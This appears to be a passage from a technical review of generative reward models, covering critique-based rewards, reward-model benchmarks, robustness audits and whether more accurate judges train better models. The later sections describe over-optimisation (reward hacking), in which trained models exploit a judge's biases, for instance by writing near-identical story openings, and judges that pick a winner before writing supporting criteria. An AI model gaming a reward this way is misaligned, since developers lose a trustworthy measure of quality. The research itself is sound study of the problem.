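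DeepSeek-GRM's scoring makes verdicts that are correct by chance a little rarer. With random scores from 1 to 10, the better of two responses would score strictly highest 45% of the time, and the best of four only about 20% of the time. But most preference data come in pairs, so developers usually can't rely on longer lists of responses.

Wang and colleagues measured how often judges reached the right verdict for poor reasons. They compared the judges' critiques with the reasons human annotators gave in HelpSteer3, and counted a critique as flawed if it didn't share enough of the annotator's main points. The critique was flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a critique could give a good reason that the annotator didn't mention.

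### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

One direct way to train a judge to write better critiques is to have it imitate HelpSteer3's written reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *EnGRICH* with 12,000 human critiques. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for a 4-billion-parameter judge but rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for a 12-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone reached 65.9% and 67.4%, respectively, although it used 60,000 pairs.

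Wang and colleagues used the human critiques to calculate a reward instead. To find an automatic way to recognise a good critique, they labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested several methods against those labels. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a critique was correct, it agreed with their labels 73% of the time. When Gemini extracted the main points of the judge's critique and the human's and compared them, agreement rose to 92%. With the cheaper GPT-5 mini, which they used in training, agreement was 49% for the first method and 86% for the second. These percentages are rough because they come from only 49 critiques, but the gap between the two methods is large for both models.

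The comparison produces an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If the human makes two main points and the judge makes three, and they share one, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. Using recall alone would let a judge improve its score by listing as many points as possible, and the researchers found that it tended to encourage this.

A critique with the wrong verdict gets a reward of 0. One with the right verdict gets 1, plus a bonus λ of at most 1 if its F1 score is above 0.5. Suppose two of the six right verdicts in the earlier GRPO example had flawed critiques. With λ = 1, the rewards are 2 for the four good critiques, 1 for the two flawed ones and 0 for the two with wrong verdicts. The advantages become +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The flawed critiques had an advantage of +0.58 when only the verdict counted, but training now makes them less likely because their advantage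 is negative.

Most of the training pairs had no human critique. Giving the bonus only to pairs with a critique worked worse than giving no bonus, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting rewards. So they trained a scalar model on the HelpSteer3 pairs to predict the bonus for pairs without a critique. They had to keep training it alongside the judge, because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

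The critiques improved. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programming answers using only the critiques. After revision, 87.2% of the answers were correct with the new judge's critiques, compared with 82.3% with critiques from a judge trained only on verdicts. The new judge also used words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

The critique reward's effect on verdicts is less certain. Wang and colleagues report a seven-benchmark average of 64.8% for their 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the full method and 61.6% without the critique reward. However, the seven scores they list for the full method average 63.4%, which reduces the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9. When the EnGRICH researchers ran the method on their own data, it scored 0.3 points higher than verdict-only training with the smaller judge and 0.2 points lower with the larger.

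### Turning human critiques into checklists

A single bonus doesn't show which points a critique missed. EnGRICH keeps that information by using two helper models during training. One writes a list of key points that a good critique of the pair should make, having learned from lists based on the 12,000 human critiques. The other marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score is:

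q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had left out the wrong point, it would have scored 6 / 8 = 0.75, so a false point lowers the score more than an omitted one. As in the earlier method, the score adds to the reward only when the verdict is right.

The marked list also helps with pairs that the judge gets wrong every time, which normally provide no training signal under GRPO. The judge rewrites one of its failed critiques using the list, without being given the right answer or told that its verdict was wrong. If the new verdict is right, the rewritten critique replaces the old one, so the group includes a success that the judge can learn from.

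EnGRICH improved both verdicts and critiques. The smaller judge averaged 69.2% accuracy and the larger 70.3%, each about three points higher than with verdict-only training. Removing the key-point score from the larger judge's reward raised the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%.

The final gain comes from both the human critiques and the ordinary preference labels. In the full method, the helper that writes the lists first trains on human critiques, then keeps learning while the judge trains, partly from pairs with no human critique. On those pairs, its lists earn a higher reward if they give better scores to critiques with the right verdict. When the helper stopped learning after its initial training, the larger judge averaged 66.7%, slightly below verdict-only training.

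### Checking one criterion at a time

A judge that writes a rubric can choose a winner first and then mark every criterion in that response's favour. Chen and colleagues designed their STEP-GRM method to discourage this. Their judge writes a list of criteria, decides for each one whether response A wins, response B wins or they tie, and then gives an overall verdict.

A separate 4-billion-parameter model, called a probe, checks these smaller decisions. It reads the two responses and one criterion, but not the other criteria or the judge's overall verdict. The judge's reward includes the share of criteria on which it agrees with the probe. If the judge marks four criteria as wins for A, and the probe's answers are A, A, tie and B, that part of the reward is 0.5. The probe stays fixed throughout training so that the two models can't adapt to each other's mistakes.

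The probe doesn't measure whether the criteria were worth using, so training also includes a second copy of the judge with a reference rubric in its prompt. The prompt describes this rubric as "expert-provided", but the only annotator named in the paper is a large language model, Qwen3.5-397B. The copy takes the evaluation the judge already wrote and computes how likely each token would have been with the rubric available.

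Training gives each token a weight of σ(5Δ), where Δ is the log of the copy's probability for that token minus the log of the judge's. If the judge gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the copy gives it 0.6, the weight is 0.97; if the probabilities are swapped, it is 0.03. The judge therefore learns mainly from the parts of its own writing that the reference rubric supports. After training, it works without the rubric, the copy or the probe.

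Chen and colleagues tested the judges on HelpSteer3 examples set aside for validation, with another Qwen model comparing their criteria with the human reasons.

| Training | Correct overall verdicts | Criteria consistent with human reasons | Correct verdicts on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Imitation, then verdict-only reinforcement learning | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
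| STEP-GRM without the reference rubric | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Verdict-only reinforcement learning improved the judge's verdicts but made its criteria worse, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady progress and missed the decline in criteria. Of the two additions, the rubric mostly improved the judge's choice of criteria, and the probe mostly improved its decisions on them. Even with the full method, the judge's criteria were consistent with the human reasons only about a third of the time.

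### Rewarding the differences that matter

In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge first lists the differences between the two responses and labels each as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, while length and formatting usually aren't unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, applies the criteria to both responses and names a winner.

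The judge first learns this sequence by imitating a larger model, which produces each step separately. The larger model writes the criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without access to the responses, which makes it harder to choose a winner first and then write criteria that favour it. The researchers discard examples with the wrong winner or with quotations that don't appear in the responses.

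The differences and criteria in the remaining examples become the reference evidence for reinforcement learning. A smaller model compares the judge's claims with that evidence, and the reward is:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if wrong) × (total match score / number of reference items)

Suppose there are four reference items and the judge makes ten claims. Only the first four claims count, and each can match only one item. If those four claims have match scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the verdict is right, the judgement gets a reward of 2/4 = 0.5. These limits stop the judge from raising its reward with a long list or with one vague claim that fits everything. Without the limit on the number of claims, the average number of differences the judge listed rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

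Multiplying the two parts also means a right verdict with no matching evidence earns no reward. When the researchers added the parts instead, a judge could still earn some reward for a plausible critique with the wrong verdict, and the results were worse.

RIGHTDIFF improved both verdicts and critiques on a test built from HelpSteer3. After imitation, the judge was 74.5% accurate and mentioned 68.3% of the reference evidence. Verdict-only reinforcement learning raised accuracy slightly, to 75.1%, but reduced the evidence mentioned to 54.1%. With the full method, accuracy was 77.7% and the judge mentioned 79.6% of the evidence. The share of judgements with the right verdict but no matching evidence was 10.8% after imitation, 22.5% after verdict-only training and 4.6% with the full method.

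A language model wrote the reference evidence for this test by putting the annotators' reasons into RIGHTDIFF's format, so the test may favour judges trained to produce that format. RIGHTDIFF and STEP-GRM also share a first author, most of their training data and their base models. Their agreement that verdict-only training harms critiques is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated groups.

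The two papers differ on whether verdict-only training also makes verdicts less accurate. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge prefers a polished response to a more accurate one, it lowered the accuracy of RIGHTDIFF's 8-billion-parameter judge from 73.5% to 71.8% but raised that of STEP-GRM's 4-billion-parameter judge from 72.1% to 73.2%. The full methods were more accurate than verdict-only training in both cases, at 76.1% for RIGHTDIFF and 74.0% for STEP-GRM.

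## How accurate are generative reward models compared with scalar ones?

On the main public benchmarks, the best scalar reward models are about as accurate as the best generative ones and often much smaller. The averages hide large differences between tasks, and some published evaluations compare a recent generative model with an old scalar one.

### How a benchmark works

A reward-model benchmark is a collection of prompts, each with a better response and a worse one. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it prefers the better response, so guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark made for reward models, had each model score the two responses separately and counted a pair as correct if the better response scored higher. The size of the gap didn't matter, so scores of 2.0 and 1.9 counted the same as scores of 2.0 and −3.0.

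*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal answers, averages the results from both response orders to reduce position bias in judges that compare the two responses directly.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge one right response and three wrong ones for most prompts, so guessing scores 25%. This is harder than choosing between two responses. A judge that prefers the right response to each wrong one 90% of the time picks the right one out of four only 73% of the time (0.9³), if its mistakes are independent. Some researchers split each item into three pairs, which brings chance back to 50% and produces higher scores, as in *RM-OPD* (2026). Two RewardBench 2 scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same scoring method.

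### What the benchmarks contain

The 2,985 RewardBench pairs range from trivial to difficult. Some of the easiest pairs contain an answer from GPT-4 Turbo and one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Each code pair contains a correct program and one with a bug. Some of the harder chat pairs include a well-written response to a slightly different prompt. People verified which response was better.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them are real user requests that earlier tests had not used. The labelling method depends on the subject. A program checks whether answers follow exact instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". For factual accuracy, two language models must agree on the label. For mathematics, Malik and colleagues used majority voting to find candidate answers and then checked every example by hand. The Ties part has questions with several right answers,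 such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The judge must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets more credit if the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

In RM-Bench, the worse response contains a deliberate, often subtle error. Each response comes in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the hard comparisons, the worse response has the more polished style.

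RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios, according to *Sailing by the Stars*, and has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. JudgeBench pairs correct answers with incorrect ones on difficult questions, including mathematics and code. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, which combines human votes on chat responses with questions that have known answers.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Safety test |
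|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Existing ratings and known errors, checked by people | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
| RewardBench 2 | Programs, language models and manual checks | One response that declines, three that comply |
| RM-Bench | Deliberate errors | Separate sets of requests to accept and to refuse |
| RMB | Human or language-model preferences | Comparisons of harmlessness |
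| JudgeBench | Known correct answers | None |
| PPE | Human votes and known correct answers | None |

The source of the labels affects the highest score a model can reach. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on older preference datasets at 60% to 70%, because annotators disagree with one another. A score of 65% may therefore be close to the best possible on human votes, but it would be poor on programs with known bugs.

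The safety tests in RewardBench and RewardBench 2 also reward different behaviour. In RewardBench, the refusal is the better response in 490 of the 740 safety pairs. In the other 250, the request is harmless but contains an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and the better response answers it. A judge that always preferred refusals would score 66%. Malik and colleagues describe each safety item in RewardBench 2 as having one response that declines and three that comply. If every item follows that pattern, the same judge would score 100%. Neither test requires a judge to decide whether a single response is safe, as a moderation classifier does.

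### A comparison on five benchmarks

In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested scalar and generative models on all of these benchmarks except JudgeBench. They also trained a generative judge, Mix-GRM, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on verdicts.

| Judge | Form | Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Scalar | 44,000 | 76.5% |
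| Mix-GRM, 8 billion, imitation only | Generative | 9,000 | 75.1% |
| Mix-GRM, 8 billion, after reinforcement learning | Generative | 30,000 | 79.4% |
| FARE, 8 billion | Generative | 2.5 million | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 16 billion | Generative | 1.4 million | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Generative, only prompted | – | 86.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Generative, only prompted | – | 87.2% |

Mix-GRM was slightly less accurate than the scalar model before reinforcement learning and 2.9 points more accurate after it. Most of that lead comes from RM-Bench, where Mix-GRM scored 82.7% and the scalar model scored 72.4%. The scalar model stayed about two points ahead on both versions of RewardBench.

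Besides their output, Mix-GRM and the scalar model differ in their base models (Qwen3 and the older Llama 3.1) and in the preference data they learned from. The prompted models did much better than either, but they are far larger general-purpose models, and no scalar model of similar size was included. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of written judgements from the effect of a more capable model.

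DeepSeek-GRM's low average should also be read with some caution, because reported scores for the model differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 76.8% on RewardBench for the 16-billion-parameter version, while *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.9%. Different prompts or sampling settings could explain the six-point gap, which is larger than the gap between most of the 8-billion-parameter models in the table.

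### Stronger scalar models

A later scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, is stronger than the Skywork model in that table. It also has 8 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 base. It ranked first in the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues published, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that they only prompted to judge. These scores use the four-response format.

| RewardBench 2 subject | Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (generative) |
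|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Exact instructions | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Staying on topic | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | 84.1% | 79.5% |

Gemini was clearly better only at mathematics, where it can work out the answer before judging. Written reasoning may not fully explain this advantage. Malik and colleagues trained scalar models on various base models, and those built on Qwen 2.5 7B did better at mathematics than those built on Llama models ten times the size. A reward model, whether scalar or generative, seems to keep much of its base model's mathematical ability.

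In a newer comparison, from June 2026, a generative judge scored only slightly higher than a scalar model. *Skill-RM* describes a judge that follows a packaged set of evaluation instructions and can use extra material for a particular example. With a 27-billion-parameter model, it averaged 86.2% on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model, averaged 85.6% with less than a third of the parameters. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to reason, averaged 70.4%. Skill-RM's larger version, with 122 billion parameters, scored lower than the 27-billion one, averaging 84.1%.

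Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 92.8% on RM-Bench without writing any critiques, about 20 points above the older Skywork model in the five-benchmark comparison. Differences in training between two scalar models can evidently matter more than whether a model is scalar or generative.

### Which tasks benefit from a critique?

In the early experiment with Gemma judges, critiques helped most with the harder mathematics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked what kind of critique suits each task.

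The judges were trained on two kinds of critique. A breadth critique covers many criteria and is made by sampling several critiques of the same pair of responses, then merging them into one list without duplicates. A depth critique covers about three criteria at most, but it begins with the judge's own attempt at the task, which the judge then uses to check the responses.

The breadth judge and the depth judge can each miss problems that the other catches. In one example, the prompt is a question in Japanese about whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and the more detailed response is in English. The breadth judge took the language into account and chose the Japanese response, while the depth judge focused on the history and chose the English one. In another example, the task is to identify the most likely of several chemical reactions. One response wrongly picks a reaction in which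 magnesium displaces potassium, a more reactive metal. The breadth judge preferred this response because it analysed more of the options. The depth judge worked out the answer first and chose correctly.

The researchers then divided the five benchmarks into preference tasks, such as chat, and correctness tasks, such as mathematics and code.

| Critiques used in training | Preference, imitation only | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, imitation only | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
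|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| Both, matched to the task | 70.0% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 78.7% |

After imitation, breadth helped with preference tasks but hurt correctness, while depth did the opposite. After reinforcement learning, the depth judge caught up on preference tasks, but the breadth judge remained 6.2 points behind on correctness. A developer choosing only one would do better with depth, although using both gave the best results.

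The breadth judge's critiques were longer than the depth judge's, averaging 824 tokens against 702, but they were not better. Because every judge wrote critiques, the experiment doesn't show how much a critique adds to a verdict alone.

Written reasoning can make a judge less accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter judge with and without a rubric that the same model had written. The rubric lowered its average score on RewardBench 2 from 56.5% to 51.3%, with the largest drop in safety, from 52.5% to 34.3%. On the original RewardBench, safety accuracy fell from 73.1% to 46.7%, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that general criteria such as detail and helpfulness favour a response that complies with a harmful request over one that refuses. These results come from one small judge, and a more capable model might write better rubrics.

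Checking a judge's rubrics during training can improve its accuracy. In *Rationale Matters*, Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained judges of images and text by giving each rubric to a second model and rewarding the judge if the second model also reached the right verdict. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.2% on VL-RewardBench but barely changed on two other benchmarks.

### Reasoning only when the judge is uncertain

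Writing a critique takes computation even when the verdict is obvious. Xue and colleagues built a judge called E-GRM that skips the reasoning on easy cases. It first generates five direct answers with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scalar model scores them to pick the best.

On the MATH problems, 58% of cases needed no written reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter version was 78.4% accurate, compared with 75.2% when it always reasoned. Xue and colleagues measured the reduction in computation and time instead of tokens. Computation fell from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations (33%), and time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds (35%). They report reductions of 49% and 62% in the paper's text, but their own table doesn't support those figures. The 49% appears to be the increase from 15.7 to 23.4 trillion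 operations.

There are other reasons for caution. The same 78.4% appears as the MATH accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version and as the accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems. MATH accuracy measures whether the model solves a problem, not whether it ranks two responses correctly. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when a majority vote replaced the scalar scorer, so the scorer contributed more than the decision to skip reasoning did.

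Agreement between repeated verdicts also doesn't always mean a case is easy. A judge that always favors polished writing could give the same wrong verdict five times and never reach the reasoning that might correct it.

The largest E-GRM, with 32 billion parameters, scored 91.5% on RewardBench and 79.2% on RM-Bench, both reward-model benchmarks. RM-Bench's breakdown by difficulty is more informative than its average.

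| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork-Reward, 8 billion (scalar) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| E-GRM, 7 billion | 79.5% | 71.3% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| E-GRM, 32 billion | 86.0% | 80.8% | 70.7% | 79.2% |

The first two judges have the same average but make different mistakes. The scalar model did very well when the better response was also the more polished one, and worse than chance when it was not. The small E-GRM's accuracy depended less on style. In reinforcement learning, a judge with the scalar model's weakness could reward polish over accuracy.

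### Changes that leave the quality the same

In *Reward Auditor* (2026, first released in December 2025), Zang, Wei and colleagues tested sensitivity to style in more detail. They audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench examples altered in ten ways that should not affect which response is better. Five of these change the prompt, such as by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the responses, such as by substituting synonyms, adding length or formatting, or translating them into another language.

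They measure loss of confidence, which can occur without any change in ranking. Suppose a scalar model scores the better response 2.0 points above the worse one, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If translation reduces the gap to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.62. The model still ranks the pair correctly, so its accuracy stays the same, but it is much closer to ranking the pair incorrectly.

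For each alteration, Zang and colleagues divide the average loss of confidence by the standard deviation of the losses across pairs. An average loss of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.5. They also randomly flip the signs of the losses many times to see how often chance would produce a result as large.

On the chat examples, 22 of the 26 models showed a statistically significant loss under at least one alteration. Changes to the responses caused larger losses than changes to the prompts, and translation and synonyms caused the largest. Losses were small for mathematics and code and larger for chat and safety, where the standard is more subjective.

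Only three of the audited models are generative, too few to settle which form is more robust. The audit does include a generative and a scalar model from the same Qwen3 8B family. The generative model's weaknesses were milder but more widespread. Translation had an effect size of 0.14 on the generative model and 0.44 on the scalar one, but the generative model had significant losses under five alterations and the scalar model under only two. Effect size also depends on how much the losses vary between pairs, so a smaller value doesn't always mean a smaller average loss.

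These weaknesses may carry over into training. Zang and colleagues used ten of the reward models to train other models in an environment with similar alterations. Reward models with larger confidence losses tended to produce worse results, relative to training without the alterations.

### Reading a benchmark score

A high score is good evidence that a judge can rank responses like those in the benchmark, but small differences between judges are often noise. RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts with exact instructions, so a score near 60% on them has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The 4.4-point gap between Skywork-Reward-V2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on those prompts could be due to chance.

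Older benchmarks also become less informative as developers optimise for them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated less strongly for other developers' models than for their own. They suggest that some of the other developers' models may be overfitted to the first version.

Most of these benchmarks test only whether a judge ranks responses in the right order. A judge that scores every bad response 0.98 and every good one 0.99 would have perfect accuracy, but developers would struggle to set a reliable threshold between those scores in a live product. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the judge's critiques are sound. And a judge that ranks a benchmark's fixed responses well may still be a poor guide for training, where the responses change as the model learns what the judge rewards.

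## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

A more accurate judge trains a better model only up to a point. Very inaccurate judges tend to train poor models, but in experiments published in 2026, the more accurate of two reasonably good judges sometimes trained the worse model.

Malik and colleagues trained language models using reward models with different RewardBench 2 scores and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% all trained models of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often gave no improvement when they and the language model being trained came from different starting models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not reliably train stronger models.

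### Over-optimisation

Training makes the model write more of whatever the judge rewards. After enough updates, the judge is comparing texts unlike any its developers tested it on.

Suppose a judge of short stories prefers surprise endings even when the rest of the story is bad. If few stories in the benchmark end with a surprise, this barely affects the judge's accuracy. But a model trained with this judge writes more surprise endings because they win comparisons, and eventually most comparisons involve the one feature that the judge handles badly.

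Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the judge's score keeps rising while quality by a separate standard stalls or falls. Pan and colleagues consider the risk substantially higher for tasks without a verifiable reward, because every available reward for those tasks only approximates quality.

### An experiment with short stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied over-optimisation in creative writing, where no program can check the result. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of stories that Reddit users had written in response to shared prompts. The judge was trained to predict which story in each pair had received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.

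This large judge then stayed fixed as the reference for the rest of the experiment. It labelled the pairs used to train smaller judges, and it later rated the models trained with those judges.

The smaller judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and came from the same Qwen3 family as the reference judge. Answer-only judges wrote just "A" or "B" and learned by supervised fine-tuning. Reasoning judges wrote a critique before giving a verdict and learned through GRPO, with a reward for the correct verdict.

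The researchers chose GRPO after comparing ways to train a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Before training, it agreed with the reference judge 60.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 60.7% when it learned to imitate its own successful critiques, 64.7% when it imitated critiques by a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% with GRPO. Trained with GRPO, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size.

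Each judge then trained a story-writing model through online direct preference optimization (DPO). For every prompt, the current version of the model writes two stories, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, the algorithm discards the pair. Otherwise, it changes the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [change for the preferred story − change for the other story])

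The "change" for a story is its log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under a frozen copy. If the change is zero for both stories, the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. If the preferred story's log-probability has risen by 10 and the other's has fallen by 10, the loss with β = 0.02 is −log σ(0.4) = 0.51. The loss therefore falls as the model becomes more likely to write the kind of story the judge prefers.

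Every ten training steps, the researchers saved sample stories for the judges to compare. They converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

### Higher ratings from less accurate judges

The answer-only judges were less accurate on the fixed pairs, but the models trained with them reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. A positive number in this table means the answer-only judge did better.

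| Size of trained model | Size of judge | Difference in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
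| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average difference is 126 points, which corresponds to the reference judge choosing the model trained with the answer-only judge about 67% of the time. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but all eight reflect only the uncertainty in the stored comparisons. A second training run with the same judge could give a different result.

Training with one of the reasoning judges led to clear over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, that judge's rating of the 4-billion-parameter model being trained rose from 1808 to 1972, while the reference judge's rating of the same model fell from 803 to 502. The two judges have separate scales, so only the directions are comparable. The fall of about 300 points means that the reference judge would choose the earlier version's story over the later version's about 85% of the time.

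Across the eight settings, models trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 rating points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for models trained by answer-only judges. But individual ratings are noisy, and in one run a model's rating rose by 128 points in ten steps. Averaging each run's five best ratings reduces this noise, and models trained by answer-only judges still rated higher in seven of the eight settings.

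Larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest models peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter model at about step 130.

Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the model it trained. With answer-only judges, the 4-billion-parameter model's peak rating rose from 1488 with a judge of its own size to 1719 with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

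### Did reasoning cause the difference?

The answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so the experiment can't show whether the difference in training or the difference in output caused the result.

A smaller test avoids this problem by comparing a reasoning judge with earlier versions of itself. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps of GRPO and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the higher-rated model. This is more direct evidence that a judge can become more accurate without becoming more useful for training, although it involves only one judge's training history.

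Raychev and colleagues also show why two equally accurate judges may not train a model equally well. Under DPO, the effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the two stories differ. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes that all favour the same feature push the model in one direction.

The choice of reference judge may also have affected the result. It is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the smaller answer-only judges, especially on stories unlike those in its training data. When a different, larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the model trained with an answer-only judge in 42 of them (52.5%), which is too close to half to confirm an advantage.

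A highly rated model could also write repetitive stories. When the model and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's highest-rated model began with the same line. A reader would notice this after a few stories, but a judge that compares two stories for one prompt has no access to the model's other stories. The reference judge was trained on votes on stories written by many different people, so its training did little to make it penalise this repetition.

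*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite pattern. As training went on, models trained with non-reasoning judges received higher rewards from those judges but lower rewards from a separate "gold-standard" judge. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with the gold-standard judge on both training and test prompts.

Both studies use a language model as the final standard, so neither shows which kind of judge trains models that people prefer. Together they suggest that whether a judge reasons doesn't by itself determine whether it is safe to optimise against. In both, the judge's own score is a poor guide to when training has stopped helping.

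### Reading a score from internal activations

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared generative judges with probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. Xie and colleagues give the model a question, a response and one criterion from a rubric. They take the list at the last token from one layer, call it h, and compute:

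p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one learned weight for each number in h, b is a learned constant, and p is the estimated probability that the response meets the criterion. Suppose h had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 1.0 and 0.8 and a constant of 0.1. The sum would be 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9, and p would be 0.71. The reward is the weighted average of p over all the criteria in the rubric.

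Training the probe changes only w and b, not the language model. For the probe used as a reward, GPT-4o supplied 3,766 labels on 500 responses for about $2.43. The researchers chose the layer by testing on responses kept out of training, and many middle and late layers worked about equally well.

A small model's activations can contain information missing from its written verdicts. On a set of science responses, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 for agreement with GPT-4o when it wrote "Yes" or "No", and 0.835 when a probe read its activations. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria the response met and one for criteria it didn't.

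The written verdicts were too lenient. In one example, the question was which process releases energy in stars. The response named the fusion of hydrogen into helium but didn't explain that mass becomes energy, which one criterion required. The written verdict marked that criterion as met, while the probe correctly marked it as unmet.

The probe did better partly because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels and the generative judge was not. Fine-tuning the same small model on such labels raised the score of its written verdicts from 0.443 to 0.708, still below the probe's.

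### A probe and a generative judge as rewards

Xie and colleagues then used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,600 questions from RaR-Science, a collection of science questions with rubrics. GPT-4o scored the trained models on 100 other questions. The agreement figures below come from the earlier test on fixed responses, where the probes learned from more labels.

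| Source of the reward | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Prompted generative judge, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Of the five models, the one trained with the most accurate probe scored lowest. The model trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe scored highest, followed by the one trained with the generative judge, which was the least accurate judge. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe took 2.33 hours of judging time, compared with 24.98 hours for the generative judge. Total training time fell only from about 11 hours to 9, because many judge calls run in parallel and the rest of the training takes just as long.

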